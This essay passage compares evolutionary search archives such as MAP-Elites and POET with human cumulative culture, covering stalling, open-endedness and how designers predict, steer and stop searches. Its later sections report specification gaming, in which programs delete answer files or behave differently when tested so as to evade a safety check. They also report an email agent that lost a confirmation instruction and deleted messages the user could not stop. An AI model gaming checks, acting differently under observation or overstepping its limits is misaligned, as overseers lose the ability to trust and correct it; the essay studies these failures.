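But unlike MAP-Elites, the people concentrated on the best program in their archive, and the variety of code fell during each contest. Their behavior was closer to the "greedy" version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which always chose the best agent as the parent. Miu and colleagues warn that such a group can settle on a poor kind of solution and neglect ideas that don't take the lead immediately.

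Old entries were sometimes still useful. In a 2009 contest called Colour Bridge, participants dropped one kind of solution for another and later returned to the first, which they could do because the store had kept it. So cumulative culture doesn't require people to cultivate weak or unusual solutions, but a store that keeps them lets a group return to them.

The contests had a central store, code that anyone could copy exactly and a score that the organisers set. If the contests are cumulative culture, as Miu and colleagues say, then none of those three features can rule out an archive. The remaining difference is that the contests had learners and an archive does not.

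People's flexibility in how they learn may be an important difference between cumulative culture and an archive. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) found in *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* that most progress came from people who switched flexibly between copying, innovating and taking risks, while habitual copiers and pure innovators contributed less. Prestige also affected whose ideas spread. CodeEvolve has a crude version of this flexibility because it explores more often when progress stalls, but it applies the same rule to every program.

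### Artefacts among language-model agents

*TerraLingua* describes a system that tries to supply the missing learners. Its agents are language models that live on a grid, look for food, send messages, reproduce and die. They can also write notes, called artefacts, that stay on the grid after the writer dies. Other agents can read, edit, move or destroy these notes. The researchers set no score for the artefacts, so the system also avoids the objection that the selection rule comes from outside.

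Each run began with 20 agents and lasted up to 3,000 time steps, but no agent could live longer than 100. The researchers ran each version of the world five times. In the main version, agents produced greetings, food maps, plans for dividing the territory and, occasionally, manifestos. One agent started a "collaboration wiki" that listed its contributors and invited others to add to it.

The most useful comparison is with a version in which agents could write artefacts but not see them. Artefacts in that version were slightly simpler, averaging 0.60 on the researchers' complexity measure against 0.68 in the main version. Chains of artefacts that built on earlier ones were also much shorter than in the main version, where the longest chain in a run averaged 175 steps.

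This directly tests whether later artefacts depended on earlier ones, and the control kept the rest of the world the same. But part of the result is close to guaranteed, since agents can hardly extend notes they can't see. The lineages are less certain than those in an ordinary archive, which records every parent, because another language model inferred them by judging which earlier artefacts had influenced each new one. All the agents ran on the same model, so two similar notes might reflect its habits instead of copying. The researchers reduced this risk, but didn't remove it, by counting only explicit reuse, modification or direct reference as influence.

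*TerraLingua* has a stronger claim to social transmission than MAP-Elites, because its agents read what others wrote and decide what to do with it. Its claim to improvement is weak, because the complexity score measures features of the text, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, and a more elaborate note isn't necessarily more useful. One artefact scored 4 out of 5 for novelty for describing an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could activate to transfer energy, although artefacts in this world are only text and can't transfer anything.

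The shared artefacts didn't help populations survive longer either. Populations that couldn't see them lasted 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main version. The researchers suggest that having less to read made the agents' decisions easier.

*TerraLingua* therefore fits the minimal definition better than it fits Mesoudi and Thornton's, while MAP-Elites has the opposite strengths, with measured improvement but no learners. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to having both, since its agents work on inherited code and a benchmark checks the result. But each agent inherits from a single parent and never sees what agents in other branches have learned. *Group-Evolving Agents* removes that restriction by letting agents share their experience, and it may be the system discussed here that most resembles the programmers in the MathWorks contests.

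## What makes archives and cultures stall

Archives and cultures can both stop improving. A human group can lose skills its ancestors had, or keep them all and find nothing new to add. An archive that copies exactly is much better protected against loss, so comparing archives with cultures helps separate these two causes of stalling.

### How a group can lose skills

People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

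At least some of this difference came from loss. At the Rocky Cape site, there were 3 stone tools for every bone tool about 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappear from the record. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. Archaeologists dispute other losses and disagree, for example, about whether the islanders had ever fished much.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, blames the smaller pool of people to learn from. In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount *a*, but copies vary by an amount *b*, and a few lucky ones surpass the original. The average skill *z* then changes in each generation by

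Δz = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The best of *N* people stands, on average, *b* × ln *N* above the group's mean, so a larger group offers a better person to copy. The 0.577*b* comes from the shape of the distribution, in which the lucky copies pull the average up. The group improves only if

N > e^(a/b − 0.577)

If *a* is 5 and *b* is 1, the threshold is about 83 learners. A group of 40 loses about 0.7 units of skill per generation, while a group of 200 gains about 0.9. Variation between copies helps because more varied mistakes are more likely to include a useful one.

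A skill that is hard to copy has a high ratio of *a* to *b* and needs a larger group to sustain it. Henrich estimates that about 800 Tasmanians were effectively learning any one skill. By his formula, a group that size could sustain ratios up to about 7.3. An isolated group could therefore keep improving its simple stone tools while its more complicated tools got worse. But nobody had measured *a* or *b* for any of these tools, so the model fits only the general pattern, not the particular losses.

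Some archaeologists argue that the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because these were no longer worthwhile in a harsh climate. Henrich responds by pointing to the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further from the equator but used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. This is a good objection to the climate explanation, but a comparison of two places can't separate the effect of population size from the other differences between them.

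### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that the result depends on everyone copying the best performer. In simulations, population size had no effect on skill when people copied the most common behaviour or only their parents. When they copied people at random, it affected skill only within a certain range. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that parents are often the main teachers, and none of the studies Vaesen and colleagues review shows a whole society copying only its best performer.

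Henrich anticipated part of this. He argued that it is cautious to assume everyone copies the most skilled person, because a group that loses skill even then would lose it faster if people chose their models less well. He also showed that if people copy the most skilled person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents the rest of the time, the whole change in average skill is multiplied by *p*, so improvement is slower but the threshold stays the same.

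The formula in the second answer gives no change when *p* is zero, so it treats learning from parents as lossless on average. It's hard to see why copying a parent would lose nothing when copying an expert loses *a*. The effect of population size also disappears as *p* approaches zero, which is the case the critics think most realistic.

Another objection is that the model tracks average skill, so it can explain why a tool disappears only if people switch to a simpler one when their skill drops. Vaesen and colleagues imagine net-fishers whose catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90 after a disease kills some of them. The survivors might take up hand-lines, but they might also practise more, trade for food or carry on as before, since there are fewer people to feed.

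Researchers also disagree about what makes a tool complex. Henrich's model treats complexity as difficulty of copying, while others count a tool's parts or the dependencies between them. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* points out that this variety could be an advantage if the definitions all gave the same result. According to Vaesen and colleagues, one alternative definition gives a population effect only under some conditions.

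Field evidence is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex toolkits. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a later assessment that more than two-thirds of tests don't support the population-size hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of food shortage predicted toolkits better than population density did. The modellers defended their approach in a reply, *Understanding Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016), but Tasmania remains a weak case for a general rule. The model is more useful for explaining how loss can happen when copying is unreliable and the original expert dies.

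### Why exact copying is not enough

A computer copies a stored solution perfectly, so *a* and *b* are both zero. Henrich's formula then gives no change for any population size, because his learners improve only through lucky errors and experiments. An archive needs mutation to supply these.

Mutation reintroduces something like *a* and *b*, since most mutants are worse than their parents and a few are better. But MAP-Elites keeps the parent until a better solution replaces it in its cell, whereas in the human model the master toolmaker dies and only the copies remain.

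With a ratio of 5, about one copier in 150 surpasses the original. In a group of 40, the chance that anybody does is only about one in four, so the group usually slips back. A MAP-Elites cell with the same odds would take about 150 attempts on average to improve. Having few trials slows this kind of archive but can't send it backwards, provided the scores are accurate.

So the limits on archives must come from elsewhere, and one of them is capacity. POET discards its oldest agents, so a skill can disappear when the last agent that has it is removed. This is closer to the Tasmanian case than anything in MAP-Elites.

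Noisy evaluation is another cause of stalling. In MAP-Elites, a solution with a lucky score can replace a better elite, and because the algorithm copies solutions exactly, it preserves the mistake. Learners in Henrich's model, by contrast, always identify the best person but copy that person badly.

The search may also run out of useful variation. Henrich argues that people soon find the improvements that ordinary experience suggests, leaving only those that are hard to work out. Mutation has the same problem because the better an elite is, the fewer small changes improve it. Language models can make larger changes, but the coding searches Pelleriti and colleagues studied increasingly brought back lines they had already deleted.

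A search can also stall because its encoding cannot express anything better. The original POET, for example, could build courses from only a few types of obstacle.

*Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits* (Suyama and Sato, 2020) shows how an archive can stall without any copying loss. In the simulation, agents wire circuits together at random, starting from a single basic component, the NAND gate. A circuit enters a shared pool if it is the first to perform, or nearly perform, one of 16 listed functions, which counts as an invention. A circuit that does an existing job with fewer gates also enters the pool and replaces the older version. Every agent can build with every circuit in the pool.

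Inventions came in bursts, with long plateaus between them. Once the pool contained a useful component, such as a circuit that computes AND, agents quickly made many others from it. After they exhausted its uses, they had to wait for another useful component. Suyama and Sato noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs an independent test. It suggests, though, that a plateau in an archive need not be permanent.

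Larger groups finished sooner. No agent working alone achieved all 16 functions within 100,000 trials, while groups of eight did so in all 20 runs, after between 37,000 and 77,000 trials. But a group of eight builds eight circuits in each trial. After adjusting for this, Suyama and Sato found that each agent in a larger group contributed fewer inventions. Adding agents still helped, but less than it helped Henrich's learners, who could lose skill and whose numbers could determine whether they progressed or declined.

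### Too much connection

In 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd reported evidence that a group can innovate less when everyone sees everyone else's ideas. In their experiment, as Suyama and Sato describe it, new discoveries opened up further possibilities, and partly connected groups innovated more than fully connected ones. A larger group was not, by itself, more likely to find the best solution.

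One explanation, modeled in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, is that separate populations build up different repertoires, and occasional migrants bring these together and make new combinations possible. The gain from a rare migration may be only temporary.

In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2024) use a simulation of 100 agents to show a drawback of connection. Each agent can invent a trait or copy one from its most successful neighbour. Traits come in levels, and an agent must have a trait at one level before it can acquire one at the next. Inventing a trait takes 10 units of effort and copying one takes 5, and each agent has 1,000 units to use over its lifetime.

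As the average number of neighbours rose, agents reached higher levels, but the population produced fewer distinct traits. The average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of neighbours. Agents with many neighbours probably copy the same few successes, so they advance quickly but have fewer alternatives to choose from. Although the model sets no upper limit on levels, progress flattened because each agent's effort was finite and newcomers had to start from nothing.

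A fully connected group's highest payoff grew with the logarithm of its size, much as in Henrich's formula. But agents in both models copy the most successful person they can see, the assumption that Vaesen and colleagues reject, so this agreement doesn't settle the dispute.

Czaplicka and colleagues then added a central program that has access to every trait and recommends the best one at the next level, at a cost of only 1 unit. This is close to an archive that everybody can read. Relying on it completely never gave the highest payoff. Payoffs were highest in a very sparse network where agents used the program about 70% of the time. Otherwise they learned from a neighbour or invented things, so different parts of the population kept producing different traits for the program to collect.

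Search algorithms restrict connection in a similar way. CodeEvolve's islands exchange programs only sometimes, which gives separate lines time to become different.

Niches provide a different kind of protection by limiting competition. In MAP-Elites, the archive is fully connected for breeding, since any elite can produce offspring for any cell, but each offspring competes only with the elite in its own cell. The MathWorks contests had neither form of protection, which is consistent with the fall in the variety of their code.

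### Optimization traps and exaptation

A group can also stall if it accepts only changes that make a tool better at its present job, because it then gets stuck at a local optimum. James Winters calls such dead ends in cultural evolution "optimization traps," and in 2019 he examined exaptation as a way out of them.

Exaptation changes what counts as an improvement. Once the fibres in the imagined fishing net started to catch fish, a change that helped them catch more fish was an improvement even if it didn't make them any better for throwing rocks.

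Goal switching changes the task more in some algorithms than in others. In standard MAP-Elites, every cell uses the same fitness function, so a solution that moves to another cell competes against different solutions but is scored the same way. A POET agent that moves to another course also faces a different task, which is closer to exaptation. POET's runs without transfer suggest that changing tasks helped agents get past points where they would have stalled with practice alone.

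But both systems can move a solution only to a niche that already exists. Borg and colleagues draw on the artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor, who distinguishes novelty that recombines known traits from novelty that exploits a new opportunity or opens up a new space of possibilities. Human exaptation can open up such a space. Cars, for instance, use the low friction of wheels and the energy released by burning fuel, and they created new needs.

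### Bounded and unbounded search

Borg and colleagues call evolution bounded when a limited ability to transmit, keep or produce changes confines it to a small space of traits. It is unbounded when those abilities are present and the surroundings leave room for exploration. They think human culture is probably the only culture that is both cumulative and unbounded. A system can be cumulative and still bounded, as with the homing pigeons that shortened their route over several generations but could not get it shorter than a straight line.

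MAP-Elites levels off like the pigeons, and we can prove this for a fixed grid. If scores are accurate, the archive's QD-score never falls. It also can't exceed the number of cells multiplied by the highest possible fitness, so it must level off.

In Mouret and Clune's retina problem, the archive can accept at most about 67 million solutions, however long the search runs. The grid has 512 × 512 cells, or 262,144. Fitness depends on how many of 256 images a network classifies correctly, so it has only 257 possible values. Each cell can therefore accept at most 257 solutions, the first when it is empty and then up to 256 improvements. A real run would probably stall long before reaching this limit, because mutation would stop finding improvements.

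An archive without a grid also fills up if it admits only solutions more than a distance *l* apart in a space of fixed size. If behaviour is a position on a line 10 units long and *l* is 1, the archive can hold at most ten solutions. To keep going, a search must be able to add new dimensions of behaviour or new problems.

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, test what happens when problems change along with solutions. Their model represents a society's technology as a string of ones and zeros and its needs as another string. Effectiveness, *E*, is 1 if the strings match exactly and falls as more edits are needed to turn one into the other. With *T* for the length of the technology string and *S* for the length of the needs string, the society produces resources

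R = S × E − T × (1 − E)

More needs bring more potential resources, but ineffective technology costs more as it grows.

Suppose the technology is 1011 and the needs are 1001. One edit separates them, so *E* is 0.75 and *R* is 3 − 1 = 2. If the needs grow to 10010, two edits out of five separate them, so *E* drops to 0.6 and *R* to 3 − 1.6 = 1.4. If the technology then changes to match the new needs, *R* rises to 5, more than the society could have produced with four needs. The larger set of needs is a stepping stone that lowers both *E* and *R* at first, so a society that accepts only changes that raise *E* will reject it.

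Two settings control how often societies adopt random changes to their technology and needs, and how often they accept only improvements. Societies start with a resource reserve of 100 and spend resources on trying changes. A run ends when both the reserve and the income are gone, after 10,000 generations, or when the technology string reaches 10,000 characters. Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

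About 98% of all runs ended because the society ran out of resources. Societies that changed almost entirely at random collapsed quickly. Those where 99% of the pressure on both strings favoured improvements survived longest, for an average of about 3,060 generations, but most stayed very simple, with strings averaging about 11 characters. A minority developed longer strings, and one reached 2,979 characters.

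Sustained growth was most likely with strong selection and noticeable randomness in both strings. Selection keeps the technology useful, and randomness lets the society take steps that have no immediate benefit. Even so, only about 11% of runs lasted 10,000 generations in the setting with the best survival, excluding settings that favour simple societies.

The 98% figure is weak evidence of how likely real societies are to fail, because it depends on which settings the researchers chose to include. The model also assumes that each additional need adds the same amount of potential, so growth in needs is beneficial by design. It shows that societies can stall even when their problems are not fixed, because needs that change too randomly can destroy a society and needs that change only to suit its current tools can keep it from advancing.

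POET admits obstacle courses that its agents have not solved yet but rejects those that are far too hard for them. A MAP-Elites grid, by contrast, keeps the same niches throughout the search, like a society whose needs never change.

### Deciding whether a search is open-ended

A growing archive is not enough to show that a search is unbounded, since it may be collecting trivial variations. Borg and colleagues favour a test that Mark Bedau and others proposed in 1998, which uses three measures:

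- diversity, the number of traits in the system at a given time;
- new evolutionary activity, the rate at which the system creates and keeps new adaptive traits;
- mean cumulative activity, which Borg and colleagues describe as the number of traits seen so far divided by the current number.

Evolution is unbounded if new activity stays positive and at least one of diversity and mean cumulative activity grows without limit. A full grid of 100 cells that has stored 1,000 solutions has a mean cumulative activity of 10. In the retina example, both measures have fixed limits, so the search cannot pass the test.

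Passing is harder to establish, because no finite run can show that growth will continue forever. Channon reported in 2001 that his artificial-life simulation, Geb, had passed, but the result covers only the period he observed. The test also depends on what counts as a trait. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every agent that works, so if each agent counts as a trait, the system's diversity grows automatically. Borg and colleagues add that the measures don't distinguish changes that build on one another from changes that don't.

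Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. The observer watches a system's outputs, which might be robots, programs or moves in a game, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error that an observer who has seen the first *t* outputs makes in predicting output *T*. The system is open-ended if its outputs are both novel and learnable:

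- Novel: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is some *T′* after *T* with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnable: whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here *E* means expected value, not effectiveness. Suppose that after seeing 10 outputs, an observer's prediction error is 2 on output 11 and 6 on output 50. The later output is harder to predict, as novelty requires. If the error on output 50 falls to 3 once the observer has seen 40 outputs, seeing more outputs has improved the prediction, as learnability requires.

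The two conditions rule out noise. Someone watching random static on a television can learn how the static is distributed, but after that nothing is new. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels stays surprising, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

This definition is more exact than saying that a system keeps producing new things, but the exactness causes problems. Novelty requires every error to be followed later by a larger one but sets no minimum increase, so errors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would qualify even though the gains shrink towards zero. Learnability, taken literally, requires every output to improve the prediction of every later one, so a single irrelevant output would disqualify a system. Both conditions also have to hold forever, so Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended over a limited time.

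Whether a system stalls also depends on the observer. Someone reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles may find them new and learnable until their memory is full. After that, forgetting an early article on derivatives makes a later one on the chain rule harder to follow. Hughes and colleagues infer that human technology can stay open-ended to humans only because people compress knowledge into a form that their collective memory can hold. Collective memory therefore limits culture in a way that storage doesn't limit an archive. Henrich's problem is similar, because knowledge that nobody can absorb is of no use to the next learner.

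By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed body of data is not open-ended, since an observer could eventually learn the data's distribution. Hughes and colleagues think a model might still combine ideas without limit if it received new material in its prompt and something outside it checked the results. Systems such as AlphaEvolve supply stored programs and a scoring program, which makes open-endedness possible but does not guarantee it.

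Hughes and colleagues also discuss four conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014 as necessary for open-ended evolution. The two that directly concern stalling are that new individuals must create new opportunities for others to meet the minimal criterion, and that the encoding must not limit how complex individuals can become. MAP-Elites fails the first, and the original POET encoded its courses as a list of numbers, which limited how complex they could be.

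### Searches that have levelled off

Few studies run a search long enough to see it stall, and fewer still use a measure that would show it. The table gives the clearest results, including those for AdA, which has no evolutionary archive. AdA is an agent that learns games in a simulated three-dimensional world, and a program chooses tasks of suitable difficulty for it from 25 billion variants.

| System | Measure | When it levelled off |
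|---|---|---|
| Original POET | New courses created and solved | After about 20,000 of 60,000 iterations |
| Enhanced POET | New courses created and solved | Still rising at 60,000 iterations, slightly more slowly after 30,000 |
| QD-Rec | Diversity of the archive | After about 100 evaluations, while the archive kept growing |
| Suyama and Sato's circuits | New inventions | Repeatedly, with further bursts between plateaus |
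| AdA | Novelty of the agent's abilities | After about one month of training, according to Hughes and colleagues |

The best evidence about a cause of stalling comes from comparing the two versions of POET, which suggests that the original stalled because its way of describing courses was limited.

Hughes and colleagues predict that POET will eventually stop once its agents can cross every possible terrain, but no run has reached that point. They attribute AdA's plateau to its limited range of tasks and the size of its neural network, and increasing either one let the agent handle a wider range of tasks. They also predict that AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times more computation.

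There is hardly any evidence on whether the newer archives stall. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 iterations on each benchmark, and the coding searches that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed ran for 100. If scores stop rising in runs this short, the search may have reached a limit or may only be between bursts of improvement.

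## Predicting and steering an open-ended search

People who run an open-ended search usually want something from it, such as a faster robot or a better program, and they want to avoid harm. Predicting, steering and stopping a search are separate abilities. For example, anyone can switch off a simulated POET run without knowing which obstacle course it would have generated next.

### Three levels of incentive

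Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain how a search can drift away from what its designer wanted. They distinguish three levels:

- The ideal objective is what the designer actually wants, which normally includes not hurting anyone.
- The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards, such as novelty or a high score.
- The agent incentives are what the agents themselves come to pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

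Any of these can differ from the others. If a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for collecting dirt, it may puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly, which satisfies the explicit incentive but not the designer's intent. Human evolution shows how agent incentives can diverge from explicit ones. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction. Hunger helped our ancestors to survive, but it now leads many people to overeat. Sexual desire encouraged reproduction, but birth control now lets people have sex without reproducing.

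In directed search, the explicit incentive nearly always translates the goal directly. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is often a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Evolution produced human intelligence although survival and reproduction don't require it. A designer who rewards survival in the hope of producing intelligence is guessing that selecting for survival will work again. The designer can't find a mistake by comparing the incentive with the goal, because the designer never meant them to match.

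This account fits novelty search well, since novelty search rewards new behavior rather than reaching the exit of a maze. It fits AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine less well, because both score programs on tasks that people want done. In those systems, the guess is mainly about which programs to keep and use as parents.

### Whether agents should outgrow their incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a gap between explicit and agent incentives, which much AI safety research treats as a fault, may sometimes be desirable. They ask readers to imagine that evolution's ideal objective was to produce beneficial general intelligence. Humans would then count as a success largely because they don't devote themselves to reproduction. Reason first spread because it helped humans survive, but they have used it to question their own desires and build institutions for other ends. A society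 organised only to maximise reproduction would have no room for love, justice or much else that people value.

Ecoffet and colleagues themselves set out a good reply for those who want aligned objectives. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent's ability and its goals are independent, so an extremely capable agent could pursue a trivial goal. In the usual example, it turns all the planet's resources into paperclips even though it can understand that paperclips don't matter much. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone gives an agent no reason to abandon a bad goal. An agent that did abandon its goal might adopt a worse one.

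The human example is weak evidence against this reply, because humans are judging their own case. People approve of the values they ended up with, so departing from evolution's incentive looks like an improvement to them. A designer who wanted as many offspring as possible would see birth control as a failure.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the outcome may depend partly on whether moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, is correct. If it is, capable agents may be more likely to reach the same moral judgements as people by reasoning. They would still have to care about those judgements, which moral realism doesn't guarantee.

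The dispute also depends on how good the explicit incentive is. An agent that outgrows a carefully chosen goal probably becomes worse, but one that outgrows a crude incentive to survive might become better. Open-ended search relies heavily on crude incentives, so its designers can't assume that an agent faithful to its incentives would be good.

To illustrate the tension between control and creativity, Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell one another. The controlled society would probably make much slower progress, but the open one might publish a better method of making biological weapons. The comparison covers only the extremes, so it doesn't show how much a modest restriction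 would slow progress.

### Whether a search would do the same thing twice

If independent runs of a search end in similar places, people can use earlier runs to predict the next one. Biologists have long disagreed about whether evolution is repeatable in this way, and *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* summarises the dispute. Stephen Jay Gould thought replaying "life's tape" would produce very different living things. Simon Conway Morris thought evolution would repeat itself, because life has a limited number of niches and each poses problems with a limited number of solutions. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) points to a middle position, in which individual mutations are unpredictable but separate species have often evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes.

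In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam ran a simulated world called Cosmos 19 times, changing only the seed for its random numbers. Cosmos contains programs that copy themselves and compete for energy. Some measures, such as population size and the programs' age at death, looked much the same in every run. Trends in others, such as program length and copying time, sometimes differed significantly between runs.

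However, when Taylor and Hallam compared how much each measure changed from one sample to the next, no run differed significantly from any other. They concluded that the runs behaved in the same general way but that small differences accumulated into different outcomes. The test used only ten samples from each run, so it could easily have missed real differences in behaviour. They advised doing at least nine runs of Cosmos before trusting a result, while the original POET experiments had only three.

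How far a search has already gone may also affect how predictable its future is. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, tested this in Avida, another world of self-copying programs, by separating the effects of adaptation, history and chance. Suppose two ancestors have fitness 10 and 20, and each founds three populations. If the first ancestor's descendants reach about 30 and the second's reach about 40, all of them have adapted, but the original gap of 10 remains as an effect of history. If all six populations reach about 50, adaptation has erased that effect. Differences between populations with the same ancestor come from chance.

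Bundy and colleagues started ten populations from the same program in a world that rewarded 38 logical functions. Although the conditions were identical, the populations reached very different levels of fitness, and the differences grew over time. The researchers then took the most common program from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 time units and let copies of it evolve for another 100,000 units in two new worlds. One world rewarded the old functions and 38 new ones, and the other rewarded only the new ones. Ten copies of each program evolved separately in each world, for a total of 600 populations.

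In the world that rewarded only new functions, adaptation affected fitness more than history did, even in the populations with the longest past. In the world that kept the old rewards, history affected fitness as much as adaptation did in those populations. Genome length, which was under only weak selection, depended mostly on history and chance in both worlds.

This matters when correcting a search late in a run. Adding a new reward to the old ones may give results that depend heavily on the particular run, whereas replacing the old rewards should make the run's history less important. A trait that the designer neither rewards nor penalises may differ between runs whatever happens to fitness. These populations had no archive of old solutions to use as parents, so the results may not carry over to MAP-Elites or POET.

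Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing open-ended searches in a similar way, by running one for a fixed time, copying its entire state, and continuing the copies with different random seeds. The distance between the copies at the end would show how much chance events after the copying mattered.

### Surprises in digital evolution

Even a repeatable result can surprise the people who designed the search. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for cases in which evolving programs or robots had surprised them, and published 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions.

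Many surprising results in evolutionary search involve a score that didn't measure what its designer meant. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, was used to fix a list-sorting program. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, GenProg scored programs by how closely their output matched files containing the correct answers. After one program deleted the files, the test gave that program and all the others perfect scores.

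In Avida, Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, then rose. The test always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving programs contained code that stopped them copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the main world. Programs now survived by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up copying, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test. He succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main world.

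Some surprises are legitimate discoveries. In an earlier Avida experiment, Richard Lenski and colleagues looked for programs that could tell whether two numbers were equal, the hardest function rewarded in the experiment. About half the populations evolved one, each in a different way, using 17 to 43 instructions. In several cases, ancestors of the successful programs carried harmful mutations, two of which had cut fitness by half. A researcher could therefore estimate the chance that the function would appear in a new run, but could not predict which program would perform it or how that program would evolve.

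The collection can't show how common surprises are, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising cases and chose the best. They also warn that such outcomes look more predictable in hindsight than they were. But the cases do show that surprises also happen outside open-ended search. GenProg had a fixed score to maximise, so it was easy to predict that scores would rise, but not how the programs would raise them.

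### What the designer can set

The designer of an open-ended search can set the conditions that produce its results but can't choose the results directly. Each choice of conditions guarantees something about the results and leaves something else undetermined.

| Choice | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The search can't produce anything that the encoding can't express | Which of the possible solutions will appear, and what effects they will have |
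| Variation | Which changes can happen in one step | Where many steps will lead |
| Behaviour descriptor | Which differences the algorithm uses to keep solutions apart | Every difference that the descriptor doesn't measure |
| Minimal criterion | Each accepted candidate passed the test at the time | Behaviour that the test didn't cover |
| Evaluator | Which scores the search favours | How a solution earns its score |
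| Capacity | How many solutions people might have to inspect at once | Whether the survivors are the useful or safe ones |

The encoding sets the firmest limit on what a search can produce. The original POET could never build an obstacle missing from its list. But limiting a solution's form doesn't necessarily limit its behaviour. In a case collected by Lehman and colleagues, students at the University of Texas wrote programs to play noughts and crosses on an endless board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their records of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

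Removing an ability can fail in a similar way. One team used MAP-Elites to explore how a robot arm could move a small box. The team had disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, but MAP-Elites found ways to hit the box that forced the gripper open and left it holding the box. The robot could then carry the box over a wide area, although its designers had expected it only to push the box.

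Variation gives designers weaker control over a search. In Peter Krcah's experiments with virtual creatures, mutation could shrink a body part but never remove it. In one swimming creature, a large block left over from early in its evolution shrank to the smallest permitted size and moved to where it interfered least, so the rule had little effect. Designers have even less control when they let a search adjust its own mutation rate. In one such experiment, the mutation rate evolved to zero, which helped in the short run because most mutations are harmful, but prevented later improvement.

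A descriptor can encourage variety along the dimensions the designer chooses, but it can't ensure that solutions will be the kind the designer imagined. Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find walking styles for a six-legged robot, describing each style by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. They expected the cell for walking without any foot touching the ground to stay empty, but MAP-Elites found a style in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

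A safety rule imposed as a minimal criterion can be evaded, as Ofria's experience shows. The search rejects whatever fails the test, but it keeps producing variants, and any that behave differently during the test can pass. His final rule worked because it checked programs where they actually lived, but that may not be acceptable if the behaviour could do real damage before the check detects it.

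The evaluator can also be a person, as in Woolley and Stanley's maze experiments, where human choices sped up the search. Ecoffet and colleagues want researchers to test whether human choices can also make the results safer. They note that a large search would need too much constant human attention, and suggest training a model of human preferences to use instead. Such a model may steer the search in unintended ways, since Earle and colleagues' substitute for Picbreeder's users narrowed the range of pictures.

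People can also shape a product after the search has made it. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations. But changing one part of a living system can go badly wrong. The release of cane toads in Australia, for example, did great ecological damage without solving the problem it was meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore offer few firm recommendations, and none of the choices in the table is a general method for steering.

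### Stopping a search

A simulation that affects nothing outside its computer is easy to stop if its resource limits work. GenProg's users once limited the processor time its programs could use, to prevent runaway computation. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit.

Stopping becomes harder when agents act outside a simulation. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an incident with OpenClaw, a language-model agent working in a user's email inbox. The user had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. As its working memory filled up, the software condensed the earlier text and lost that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

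Sheth and colleagues treat this as a precursor of what open-ended systems might do. It wasn't an open-ended search, and the failure came from lost text rather than accumulated novelty. But long runs make such losses more likely, and an agent that adapts as it goes could lose a constraint in many other ways.

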